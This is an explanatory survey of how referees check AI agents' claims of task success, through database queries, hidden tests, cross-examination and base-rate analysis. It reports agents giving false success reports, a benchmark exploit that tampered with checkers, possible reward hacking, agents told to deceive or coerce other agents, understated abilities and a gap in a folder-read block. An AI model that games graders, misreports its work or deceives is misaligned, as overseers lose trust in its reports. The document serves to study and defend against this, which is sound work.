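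In one of Flynt's cases, set in a simulated company, an agent was asked whether anyone had created a certain page involving an employee called Jamie on March 2, 2026. The agent said no and gave a fluent explanation, but the page existed. The search log explains the error, since the agent never opened the page. Two models that saw only the question and the written answer rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, and one praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the company's document system). GroundEval scored the answer zero because it was wrong. The case shows how little the answer alone reveals, but because neither model had seen the log, it doesn't show that a model with the log would have missed the problem.

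The program can also catch correct answers based on evidence the agent should not have used. Suppose the question is whether an employee could have known on March 5 that a customer was likely to leave. An agent that answers "yes" from a report dated March 12 may be right, and so pass a check of the answer alone, but it has used evidence that did not exist on March 5.

Flynt's log contains only what the recording software captures, so it omits a document that someone pasted into the agent's instructions beforehand. A record that the agent opened a page also doesn't establish that it took in what the page says. The scores call for some caution too, because on questions about whether something had happened, the agent scored lower with access to the documents (0.359) than without it (0.487). The scoring may be partly responsible, or the searches may have misled the agent.

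CAISI's review tool combines transcript reading by models with a check of the outcome. Several models read each transcript with a list of known forms of cheating, and the tool averages their confidence scores. People then confirmed the cases of successful cheating that CAISI reported, although the tool may have missed others. At first the models had trouble telling from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI began giving them the scoring program's result and the intended solution, and left them to judge how the agent had reached that result.

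## How does a referee check a claim against the actual state of the system?

The simplest kind of referee is a program written before the run, such as the scoring program whose results CAISI gave to its transcript readers. When the agent stops, the program compares the final state of the system with the state that the task requires. This kind of referee is fixed because it runs the same checks however the agent did the task. A self-directed referee starts after the run and chooses its checks to suit the task and what the agent left behind.

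### Checks written before the run

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark whose successor supplied most of the runs in Advani's study. An agent talks to a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and uses tools that read or change a database. For each task, the designers wrote down the changes a correct agent would make. When the conversation ends, a program compares the agent's database with the one those changes produce, and the agent fails unless the two are identical.

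In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop's rules allow only one of these. The correct outcome is the return, refunded to her credit card. The agent may look up any number of records and word its messages freely. It must also tell her two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The program checks this by searching the transcript of the agent's messages for those digits, so it would pass a message that gave the right number for the wrong reason.

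Comparing the whole database catches mistakes that nobody anticipated. If the agent also changed the customer's address, the run would fail even though the designers never wrote a check for addresses. But this method requires every task to have exactly one right outcome. If a customer has two cards and her instructions don't say which to use, a correct run can leave the database in a different state than expected and fail. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times, partly to find such ambiguities. When they read 40 failed runs by GPT-4o, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions.

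Yao and colleagues note that the database can also match when the agent has broken a rule, such as by processing a return without the customer's confirmation. Researchers still use the method. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) checks only the final state, as researchers usually do when reporting τ-bench results. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) requires an exact match after the agent has built an on-screen form, the user has filled it in and the agent has acted on the answers. It contrasts this check with ToolSandbox, a benchmark that also checks for milestones along the way and events that must not happen. A list of forbidden events could include the unconfirmed return.

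A fixed referee also has to run where the agent can't tamper with it. *Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving a single task. It worked because the official checkers ran their tests in a software environment that the agent or its code could modify, and then accepted the output.

*SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) avoids this by scoring the agent's work with a checker that the agent never sees, on a machine it can't reach. The agent builds or repairs one of five software components, such as a cache or a data compressor, and hidden tests then check whether the component works. Hickey ran these tests on 44 versions of the components with planted bugs, and the tests caught all 44. He acknowledges that this is the most favorable measure of the tests' quality, because the bugs and the tests were developed side by side.

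Fixed tests take little time to run. Hickey designed his first experiment to compare costs and ran the tests only afterwards, when they took 246 seconds for 43 runs. An initial count showed five failures, but in four of them the agent had never started, and the testing program had returned an error that looked like a failed test. Of the other 39 runs, 35 passed, one failed, and three stopped at a spending limit. Without a separate result for "nothing to test", the four runs that never started would have counted as bad work by the agent.

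Hickey also found a gap in the block he had set up to keep the agent from reading certain folders. A test had apparently confirmed that the block worked, but both the block and the test covered only commands that the agent ran through the shell. The agent could still read the folders with its built-in file reader, though no agent had done so in 278 logged runs from an earlier experiment. Tests stored on another machine remain secret even if a block like this one fails.

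### When a model writes the check

Benchmark designers can write a checker for every task. This is impractical for an airline that receives thousands of different requests, but it could ask a model to write the checkers. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks, then ran them on 4,993 hidden test solutions, some valid and some not.

The models' checkers were too strict. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. On tasks where success depends on the state of a system, they accepted an average of 27.7% of valid solutions. Most of the wrong rejections that Yin and colleagues analyzed came from checkers that rejected every solution.

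One of these concerned a bank customer who wanted to close a credit card. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker whose list of permitted tools omitted a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine valid test solutions used that lookup, so the checker rejected them all. The model had never confirmed that a complete correct solution would pass.

Claude Opus 4.8 did better on a shop task by carrying out the required exchange itself in a test environment and using the resulting database as the standard for its checker. The checker accepted all nine valid solutions and rejected all eight invalid ones. This is essentially the τ-bench method, except that a model supplies the correct outcome, so it works only if the model can do the task.

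Official checkers, by contrast, tend to be too lenient. Yin and colleagues had to discard all 37 tasks they had taken from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 35 of those tasks, the official program counted skipped tests as passes.

A referee that starts after the run has an easier job than a model that writes a checker in advance, because it can examine the one solution it needs to judge instead of anticipating every acceptable way of doing the task. VeriCUA, from Sun and colleagues, checks after the run and uses the result of each check to choose the next.

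### How a self-directed referee reaches a verdict

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* describes the process in more detail. Its referee receives the task, the record of the run, the agent's final answer and the files or other state that the agent left behind. If a snapshot from before the run exists, the referee gets that too. It then works through these steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** A model turns the agent's record and answer into short statements that could be false, and notes which of them depend on others. This happens before any check, so the results can't affect what counts as a claim.
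2. **Derive the acceptance conditions.** Another model lists what must be true for the task to be complete. It sees the task and some information about the starting state, but neither the agent's account nor its finished work. Otherwise an agent that reported "the provided tests pass" might turn passing those tests into the goal.
3. **Challenge the conditions.** A critic looks for a case in which every condition holds but the task isn't done, and for a case in which the task is done but a condition fails. If an objection still stands after four rounds, the claim remains unverified.
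4. **Propose a check.** For each condition, a model suggests a procedure, such as running a test, reading a file or doing a calculation.
5. **Run the check.** A separate model carries it out and saves the output.
6. **Review the evidence.** Another model decides whether the check really tested the condition and whether it ran as proposed. It can order up to three reruns.
7. **Compute the verdict.** An ordinary program combines the results by fixed rules, so no model can award a pass directly.

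Each condition also specifies the kind of evidence it needs. Record evidence shows what the agent's tools returned during the run, while world evidence comes from the state the agent left behind. If a condition requires world evidence, record evidence can neither satisfy nor refute it. If the evidence for the final outcome comes entirely from the record, the verdict is "unverified". Without these rules, the referee could pass the contract edit that never reached the disk, just as a transcript judge would.

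*Veritas* applies a similar rule. If comparing the state before and after the run can settle a question, nothing in the conversation can override the result. In one customer-service run, the customer gave her date of birth in the chat, but the database had no record of an identity check. A checker written without the rule accepted the run because of the date of birth, while the *Veritas* checker rejected it.

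### The refund, query by query

Suppose the airline customer had asked the agent to move reservation K7Q2 to flight 208 and to refund the fare difference to the card she paid with. The agent reports that it did both and that it refunded $686. The steps in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* apply here, although it was not built for airlines and the table names below are invented.

The referee extracts four claims from the agent's message, one about the new flight and three about the refund (its existence, amount and destination). It derives the acceptance conditions separately, from the customer's request. The model that writes these conditions isn't given the agent's message, so they don't mention $686. They require the refund to equal the old fare minus the new one. If the agent had miscalculated, refunded $412 and accurately reported that amount, a referee that checked only the agent's claims would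 pass the run, but the condition derived from the request would catch the error.

Next, the critic attacks the conditions. "A refund row exists" is too weak, because the payment system might have declined the refund. "There is exactly one refund row" is too strict, because the agent could correctly have paid $600 and $86 separately. The referee therefore adds up all accepted refunds for this reservation and runs the following queries:

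```sql
-- Current flight
SELECT flight FROM reservations
WHERE id = 'K7Q2';

-- Original payment and card
SELECT card_id, amount FROM payments
WHERE reservation_id = 'K7Q2';

-- Price of the new flight
SELECT price FROM fares
WHERE flight = '208' AND class = 'economy';

-- Refunds accepted since the run began
SELECT card_id, SUM(amount) AS refunded
FROM refunds
WHERE reservation_id = 'K7Q2'
  AND status = 'accepted'
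  AND created_at >= '2026-10-05 14:00'
GROUP BY card_id;
```

The first query returns flight 208. The next two return a payment of $1,102 and a new fare of $416, so the customer should get $686 back. The last query returns nothing.

An empty result could also come from a mistyped reservation number or from a query to a test copy of the database. The reviewing model should rule these out before accepting the result, for example by running the same query for a reservation known to have a refund. If that query finds the refund, the verdict on the agent's claim is "refuted".

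With different evidence, the same rules would lead to other verdicts:

| Verdict | When the program gives it | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition holds on conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the world | The flight, amount and card all match |
| Supported | Every condition holds, but some of the evidence needs a stated assumption | The refund row shows only the card's last four digits, which the referee assumes identify the card |
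| Partial | Nothing contradicts the claim, but at least one condition can't be checked | The referee can read reservations but has no access to refunds |
| Unverified | A check fails to finish, or all the evidence comes from the record | The refund query times out |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a required condition is false | The refunds table has no matching row |

A failed check never counts as a pass or a refutation. The program treats a check as failed if it relies on the wrong evidence, such as the refund tool's "success" message for a condition about the refunds table, or if its evidence against the agent is inconclusive. If the agent breaks a condition that is desirable but not required, the verdict can be "partial" at best.

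If read literally, these rules also rate a claim "partial" when none of its conditions can be checked, and "partial" ranks above "unverified". That seems too generous for a claim with no evidence for it.

The final verdict covers only whether the task is complete. If the agent also falsely claimed to have emailed a receipt that the customer hadn't asked for, that claim would get its own "refuted" verdict, but the task could still pass. The verdicts on individual claims show whether the agent's report is accurate.

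### How well does Agent-as-a-Verifier work?

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* tested the referee on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded runs per task. The referee had to pick a successful run for each task. Every run had succeeded on 50 tasks and none had on three, so only the other 36 could test the referee's choice.

The referee got credit on 30 of those 36 tasks. A transcript scorer, which used the same model to rate the recorded runs without running any checks, got credit on 24. Over all 89 tasks, the referee got 80 and the transcript scorer got 74, out of a possible 86. The strongest alternative was a transcript scorer with a different model and a finer scoring method, which got about 28 of the 36, about two fewer than the referee.

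The transcript scorer did poorly partly because it gave most runs nearly the same rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, 77% of its scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55, so its choice of run often depended on tiny differences. The referee's five grades separate runs more clearly but can produce ties. A task counted as solved if any top-ranked run succeeded, even if a failed run tied with it. A user who had to pick one of the tied runs could score below 30 out of 36.

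The comparison also doesn't control for computing time. The original agent took about three minutes per run, the transcript scorer took seconds per comparison, and the referee took tens of minutes to check each run.

The referee needed the final state of each run, but the published data contained only recordings. The researchers therefore repeated each run's commands in a copy of the original environment and saved the resulting state. This makes old runs checkable, but the saved state may differ from the original if a command depended on the time, on chance or on a website that has since changed. For live services such as an airline's booking system, replaying a run would also require a copy of the database from before the run. Saving the state when the agent finishes is much easier than replaying the run later.

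Six of the 36 tasks went wrong, for three reasons:

- In two tasks, the referee passed a failed run because it had compared the agent's work with something the agent itself had produced. In one of them, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and the referee took the agent's repaired version as the standard for what the database should contain.
- In two, it rejected the only successful run because it read an instruction too literally. One task named three code libraries, and the referee objected when a program also loaded a standard module called `sys`.
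- In two, it couldn't run the decisive checks. One of these required an image-recognition model that didn't work in the referee's environment.

The repaired database is evidence from the world, but the agent wrote it itself, as it did the refund note in the customer's file. The rule about record evidence therefore doesn't prevent this mistake.

A stronger model avoided some of the original model's errors. On a task that asked for the fifth most relevant document in a list, the original model accepted a wrong answer because it relied on the agent's own ranking. The stronger model wrote only that the agent had reported this ranking, and returned "partial". But it still made the errors of accepting the repaired database and objecting to `sys`.

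#### Giving the results to a working agent

The referee can also check claims while the agent is still working. In a second experiment, the agent submitted claims as it went. If the referee refuted a claim, the agent saw the refutation and the evidence behind it. On the mathematics and command-line tasks, an agent that tried to finish without an approved result had to continue, up to three times per final claim.

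| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the referee | Solved only with the referee | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

Across the three benchmarks, the referee's help was associated with 30 tasks gained and 9 lost. If the referee made no difference, a split this uneven would happen about once in a thousand experiments. On one of the mathematics problems, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The referee refuted the answer with a mathematical argument, and the agent then corrected it.

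Some of the gain may come from extra time. Runs with the referee took roughly ten times as long, and on two of the benchmarks the agent had to keep working when it would otherwise have stopped. The CyberGym result is more convincing in this respect because both versions of the agent had the same two-hour limit and neither was forced to continue. But the referee still used extra computation, and each version attempted each task only once.

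#### A disagreement with the official grader

In one case, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* rejected a run that the benchmark's grader had passed. The task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, a number and a vector that must together satisfy a stated equation. The referee tried the program on 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the answer did not satisfy the equation. The benchmark's grader missed this because it checked the answer for only one random matrix of each size. Its speed test used many more matrices but did not check the answers.

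The paper describes this as reward hacking, which means exploiting the grader instead of doing the task properly. An ordinary numerical bug seems about as likely, since the failure appeared only when the matrix contained numbers of very different sizes. However, the agent kept the code after one of its own tests revealed a similar error. In either case, the referee's correct objection would count as a mistake under the benchmark's labels.

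### Did the agent make the change, and nothing else?

A correct final state doesn't prove that the agent made the change or that it changed nothing else. Suppose an agent says it moved a customer's reservation to flight 208, and the referee finds the reservation on that flight. The customer may have moved it herself before the run, or the agent may have moved it but also accidentally canceled her hotel.

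In *Task-State Governance*, Yang and colleagues describe a system that controls apps through the screen. A separate verifier inspects new screenshots and accepts a task as complete only if it sees evidence that the agent made the requested change. It also checks that a list of protected facts has stayed the same. If the task is to postpone a meeting by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight the user has already booked must not.

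The airline's referee can test both conditions by running a query before the agent starts and again after it finishes:

```sql
SELECT id, flight, seat, bags, status
FROM reservations
WHERE customer_id = 'C310'
ORDER BY id;
```

Only the flight for K7Q2 should differ, though the seat may also change if the old one doesn't exist on flight 208. The referee would need similar comparisons for payments and hotel bookings. If K7Q2 was already on flight 208 in the first result, the agent's claim to have moved it is false, even though the customer has the flight she wanted.

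A difference between the two results shows that something changed during the run, but not who changed it. An airline employee could have moved the reservation at the same time. To check whether the agent made the change, the referee can look in the record for a tool call that matches the new database entry. The record is useful here because the claim is partly about what the agent did.

τ-bench gets the second condition automatically, since any unexpected difference in the database causes a failure. That works in a simulation where nobody else makes changes. In a real airline database, thousands of unrelated rows may change during a single conversation, so a referee has to choose which facts to protect. It can then miss damage to anything left off the list.

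Yang and colleagues tested their system on 36 tasks and scored the results with a separate program that could read the apps' internal state. Their system met every applicable requirement in 21 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly on the screen and 17 for one that planned its actions first. All three used GPT-5.6-sol. The direct agent often stopped before a website had finished saving its changes, and the planning agent sometimes altered neighboring form fields when it revised its plan. The two conditions should catch failures like these.

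A lead of three tasks out of 36 could easily be due to chance, though. The system also differed from the other agents in ways unrelated to checking. For example, it could undo its own actions, which some of the tasks required. It also took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent.

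## What can be learned by asking the agent again?

A referee can't always settle a claim by reading the system. It may lack access, or the claim may rest on reasoning that isn't recorded in a database, such as the airline agent's statement that a change of flight entitles the customer to $686. The referee can still ask the agent. How useful the answer is depends on what the agent can see of the first run when it answers.

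### Three ways to ask again

The referee can continue the same conversation with a follow-up question such as "Did the refund go through?" The agent still has its tool calls and their results in its context, so it may notice an error message that it overlooked earlier. But the context also includes its earlier claim, which it may repeat.

An agent in a fresh session can see neither the record nor the claim, so asking it again can test only whether a result such as the $686 recurs, not what the agent originally did.

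When the agent reruns the whole task in a copy of the environment, it also makes every choice again, including which records to look up and which fare rule to apply.

| Procedure | What the agent can see | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question in the same conversation | Its first answer and the record of the run | Whether the agent notices or admits a problem, and whether its statements fit together | Whether the record matches the system |
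| Same question in a fresh session | The question and any facts supplied with it | Whether a particular result recurs | What the agent did in the first run |
| Complete second run | The original task | Whether the whole procedure leads to the same result | Whether the first run succeeded |

### How the methods developed

Three papers established the main methods in 2023, before most research on agents' reports of their own actions. They dealt with facts that language models state from memory.

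*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) starts from the idea that facts a model has learned will recur across its answers, while invented details will change from one answer to the next. The study used GPT-3 to write 238 short Wikipedia-style biographies, then to generate 20 more versions of each from the same prompt. In one variant, a model checked each sentence of the original against every new version. The more versions failed to support a sentence, the more likely this variant considered it to be invented.

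This method identified inaccurate sentences better than the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its own words. However, 73% of the 1,908 sentences contained an error, so a checker that flagged every sentence would have been right 73% of the time.

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) used follow-up questions instead. One model, the examiner, cross-examines the model that made the claim. The same model can play both roles with different prompts. In the paper's example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the model answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the original claim.

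On four sets of factual questions, asking GPT-3 "Are you sure?" led it to withdraw only 18% to 23% of its false claims, while three cross-examinations with a majority vote caught 71% to 78%. Between 79% and 83% of the claims rejected by cross-examination were false. The examiner reached no conclusion in about 9% of GPT-3's examinations. These counted as rejections, so some of the wrong rejections were really abstentions.

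### Why hide the first answer?

A language model generates each word based on all the text before it. If that text already lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. The second answer then agrees with the first partly because the model copied the first.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this. Their method has four steps:

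1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

They tested several forms of the third step. In the joint form, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in the prompt. The two-step form leaves the draft out when the model answers. The factored form also puts each question in a separate prompt, so that the answers can't influence each other.

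On questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", 17% of the names in the original model's lists were correct. This rose to 29% with the joint form, 36% with the two-step form and 32% with the factored form. Hiding the draft also helped on a harder set of lists, but on short factual questions the joint and factored forms both had 50% precision. All these results come from Llama 65B, now an old model.

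The corrections also removed some true answers. With the two-step form, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

Hiding the draft from the model does little good if the question repeats the draft's claim. "Where was Clinton born?" is therefore a better check than "Was Clinton born in New York?" For the same reason, a referee should ask how much the customer is owed rather than whether she is owed $686.

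Later work trained models to check themselves in this way. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) builds training examples in which a more capable model writes the verification question. The model being trained answers it without using its first response, then answers the original question again. The method covers only short factual questions with a known answer.

### Which errors does repetition find?

Suppose a referee asks the same question in five fresh sessions and flags a claim if fewer than three of the answers repeat it. If each answer repeats the claim with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a flag is

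(1 − *p*)⁵ + 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴ + 10*p*²(1 − *p*)³.

The three terms are the chances that the claim recurs zero times, once and twice. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Type of claim | Chance that a fresh answer repeats it | Chance that the referee flags it |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Random error | 0.4 | 68% |
| Stable error | 0.9 | 0.9% |

The rule catches about two-thirds of the random errors and raises few false alarms. But it cannot distinguish a stable error from a true claim, because the agent repeats both equally often.

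More repetition sharpens this contrast. With 15 sessions and a flag for fewer than eight matching answers, the referee would catch 79% of the random errors but only about 0.003% of the stable ones. The extra sessions give a better estimate of how often the answer recurs, but an answer can recur often and still be wrong.

Cohen and colleagues read 96 cross-examinations and found that some errors persisted under questioning. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six vertices and eight faces). When asked how many vertices an octahedron has, the model again answered eight and described each as a point where three edges meet. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner wrongly accepted a false claim, the model had given at least one false answer during questioning. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model may hold a consistent set of false beliefs.

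They also asked the models to make up false claims on purpose. A single cross-examination caught between 66% and 98% of GPT-3's deliberate falsehoods, depending on the question set, compared with 65% to 70% of its ordinary errors. Deliberate falsehoods are probably easier to catch because they conflict with what the model would otherwise answer, while ordinary errors may not. The method may therefore find fewer ordinary errors than a high detection rate on deliberate falsehoods suggests.

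### How much does an honest rerun differ from itself?

The low false-alarm rate in the invented example depends on true claims recurring 90% of the time. If they recurred only half the time, as might happen with long summaries that the agent words differently each time, the same rule would flag half of them. A referee needs to know how much an honest agent's answers normally vary between runs before treating disagreement as evidence of error.

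*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) measured this for an agent that builds a knowledge graph, a network of facts and the connections between them. The agent built its graph from 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from papers that had since been retracted. An obvious way to find what depended on the retracted papers is to rebuild the graph without them and look for differences.

Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed 6,248. Each count covers items found in only one of the two graphs being compared, so it can exceed the 24,381 items in the original graph. Ordinary variation between builds was therefore almost five times as large as the effect the comparison was supposed to reveal. Leaving out the retracted papers changed fewer items than rebuilding from the same abstracts, presumably because the software reused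 saved answers wherever the input hadn't changed.

Most of the differences were in connections that a program derives from the agent's facts by fixed rules, so a small change in the facts can produce many changes in the graph. The two builds also had no summary in common, but the comparison counted only exact matches, so at least some of these summaries may have made the same points in different words.

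A failed rerun can look like an extreme disagreement. The software once saved a usage-limit message as if it were the agent's answer and returned it for 1,123 prompts. As a result, two builds contained no extracted facts, and Choudhary nearly used one as the honest rerun. An automatic check for empty graphs caught the problem.

#### Asking a narrower question

Choudhary asked about one item at a time instead of comparing whole graphs. When the agent created an item, it also had to state the supporting evidence. If it said that either paper A or paper B was enough, the item should survive a retraction of paper A. Choudhary would test this by removing paper A and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from the remaining evidence. The item survived if at least four answers were yes, failed if at most one was, and was otherwise "undecided".

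An undecided band like this would also help in the invented example:

| Type of claim | Accepted (4 or 5 matches) | Undecided (2 or 3) | Flagged (0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | 92% | 8% | 0.05% |
| Random error | 9% | 58% | 34% |
| Stable error | 92% | 8% | 0.05% |

The referee now accepts 9% of random errors, down from 32%, but more than half of them need another kind of check. It still usually accepts stable errors.

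Choudhary tested the agent's statements of evidence by removing the retracted papers and, separately, a type of relationship judged unreliable. For decisions that two names referred to the same thing, the statements matched the five new answers 68% and 85% of the time. For summaries, they matched 33% and 36% of the time, and in every mismatch the summary should have survived according to the agent but did not.

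The agent had given one list of evidence for a whole summary, although different sentences were based on different papers. When it listed the evidence for each sentence, agreement rose to 100% and 88%. The original tests covered only 7 to 29 items each, but ten further sets of random removals also showed more errors for summaries than for names.

In these tests, the model could see its earlier conclusion. Choudhary expected that hiding it would make the model less likely to reach the same conclusion again. For decisions about names, the opposite happened, and the model more often judged that two names matched, apparently because the names looked alike or it already had information about them.

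Hiding the first answer keeps the model from copying it, but the model can still answer from memory. The test therefore shows whether the model would reach the conclusion again, not whether the remaining papers support it.

### Do agents admit false statements when asked?

A follow-up question in the same conversation can be about what the agent said or did. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) used such a question in *Inter-Agent Influence*, a study of how agents influence each other. In most scenarios, one agent tried to get a second agent to approve something the second agent should have rejected, such as code with a security flaw. The first agent was instructed to persuade, deceive or coerce the second, or was given no instruction to influence it.

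Afterwards, the researchers asked the first agent whether it had said anything it believed at the time to be false. A separate model, the scorer, compared the agent's statements with the scenario's documents. The last column below is calculated from the published shares for the three scenarios that involved an approval decision.

| Instruction to the agent | Runs with a false claim | Share of those runs in which the agent admitted a falsehood |
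|---|---|---|
| No instruction to influence | 3.5% | About 17% |
| Persuade, without inventing facts | 57% | 32% |
| Coerce | 42% | 47% |
| Deceive | 78% | 84% |

Agents admitted falsehoods most often when their instructions had told them to deceive. Agents whose instructions forbade making things up may have admitted fewer because doing so would also have meant admitting disobedience. But some agents may have believed what they said, and a follow-up question can reveal only falsehoods that the agent recognizes. The admission rate varied by model, from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

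An audit of 104 transcripts found that 23% of the scorer's false-claim flags were wrong. For example, the scorer had flagged agents for repeating text a tool had returned or for stating a role the researchers had assigned. Smith and colleagues then removed five common kinds of mistaken flag from all the transcripts.

In another 2,768 transcripts, the agent admitted a falsehood but the scorer had flagged none. The researchers had the listed statements checked again and downgraded 1,973 of these self-reports (71%) to "accurate" because none of the statements was a verifiable falsehood. The agents may still have been right to admit these statements. For instance, an agent might have overstated its own confidence, and no document could confirm or refute that.

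The other 795 admissions each identified a verifiable falsehood. The follow-up question therefore revealed false statements that the scorer had missed, but a referee that accepted every admission would have recorded many it couldn't substantiate. An admission is best treated as a lead for the referee to check.

These agents mostly had instructions to influence someone, so the rates say little about agents reporting on ordinary work.

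### Can a test show that an agent is understating its ability?

An agent can also understate its abilities. One agent in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study wrongly said it had no web access. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical argument about which claims of this kind a test can refute, focusing on the basic ability to tell two inputs apart.

Suppose two fare rules differ by one word, and one allows a refund while the other doesn't. An agent says that it can tell them apart, but both look the same to it. Write *P*(*s*) for what the agent perceives of an input *s*, and *E* for the step that turns a perception into a reply. If *P*(*s*₁) = *P*(*s*₂), then

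*E*(*P*(*s*₁)) = *E*(*P*(*s*₂)).

The agent must give the same reply to both rules, so it gets at least one wrong. Asking about both refutes its claim.

Now suppose the agent can tell the rules apart but says it can't. It can ignore the difference and reply exactly as a weaker agent would, so no test based only on its replies can distinguish the two. Such a test can therefore show that an agent overstates its ability, but not that it understates it.

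The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The reply depends only on how the agent perceives the current input. The agent carries nothing over from earlier questions, and any random element in its replies stays fixed.
- The evaluator can tell the two inputs apart and asks about both, and no single reply is acceptable for both.
- An agent that understates its ability can work out how the weaker agent would reply, and does so consistently. Mahran proves that suitable replies exist, not that they are easy to produce.

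If replies are random, an agent that can't distinguish the inputs may pass by luck. Let λ be the chance that it gives the reply that is right for the first input. Its chance of giving the right reply for the second is at most 1 − λ, so its chance of getting both right is at most λ(1 − λ), which can't exceed 1/4. If the evaluator asks about each input *m* times, the limit falls to 4⁻ᵐ.

This calculation requires independent replies, such as those from fresh sessions. In a single conversation, the agent could remember its first reply and give the other one next. It would then pass half the time without telling the inputs apart, even if the evaluator chose the order at random.

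The result also shows less about competence than the word "ability" may suggest, because an agent can notice that two fare rules differ and still calculate both refunds incorrectly. Asking an honest agent which differences it misses does not help either. An agent that always reads an 8 as a 3 cannot report that it misses the difference, because the two digits look identical to it.

Mahran also argues that repeated answers from the same judge don't improve its ability to tell things apart. Repetition can correct occasional slips, when the judge misses a difference it is able to notice, but it can't help with a difference the judge never notices. The argument is therefore compatible with the results of Cohen and colleagues, who caught more of GPT-3's errors with three cross-examinations than with one.

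A referee could test the agent's claim that it had no web access by looking at the settings of the agent's environment or by running the command directly. Neither check depends on the agent choosing to show what it can do.

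## Why can an accurate referee still produce mostly false alarms?

A referee will sometimes reject a true claim, whether it queries a database, repeats a calculation or questions the agent again. If false claims are rare, these mistakes can outnumber the false claims it catches, even when about nine in ten of its verdicts are right.

### How the base rate changes precision

Suppose an airline's referee catches 80% of false refund claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. The table shows its results for 1,000 claims from an unreliable agent and 1,000 from a reliable one.

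| | 20% of claims are false | 2% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| True claims rejected | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Precision of a rejection | 160 of 240 (67%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Precision of an acceptance | 720 of 760 (95%) | 882 of 886 (99.5%) |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 88% | 90% |

With the reliable agent, six of every seven rejections are false alarms. This is not visible in the share of correct verdicts because most correct verdicts are acceptances.

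Let *f* be the base rate, *c* the share of false claims that the referee catches and *w* the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects. Then

precision of a rejection = *fc* / (*fc* + (1 − *f*)*w*).

When *f* is small, precision depends much more on *w* than on *c*. With the reliable agent, catching every false claim would raise precision only from 14% to 17%, while cutting wrong rejections from 10% to 1% would raise it to 62%.

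Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 came from intruders. Even if the software flagged all 20 and only one in 100,000 of the others, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one in 1,000 of the others, about 98% would be false. He expected security staff to learn to ignore such alarms even if they had time to investigate them all, but he didn't test this.

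False claims are currently much more common among agents' claims than intrusions are in Axelsson's logs. In Kumar and colleagues' desktop study, about 19% of the stronger agent's success claims were false, which is close to the 20% column. But as agents improve, the share of false claims will fall toward the 2% column, and if the referee stays the same, a larger share of its rejections will be false alarms.

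The referee's error rates may change too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that a model that checks software fixes was more lenient on easy problems than on hard ones. It recommends measuring a verifier again whenever the model that produces the work changes.

### Likelihood ratios

The formula is easier to use with odds. A base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4 that a claim is false, and a base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. After a rejection,

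odds that the claim is false = *f* / (1 − *f*) × *c* / *w*.

The last factor, *c*/*w*, is the likelihood ratio of a rejection, or how many times more likely the referee is to reject a false claim than a true one. For the airline's referee it is 0.8/0.1 = 8, so a rejection raises the odds that a claim is false from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, or from 1 to 49 to 8 to 49. At a 2% base rate, a rejection is more likely to be right than wrong only if the ratio exceeds 49.

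An acceptance has a different likelihood ratio from a rejection. *Odds Law* (2026) divides the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts by the share of wrong answers it accepts. For the airline's referee, this gives 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Like precision, a likelihood ratio means little unless the report states which verdict it describes.

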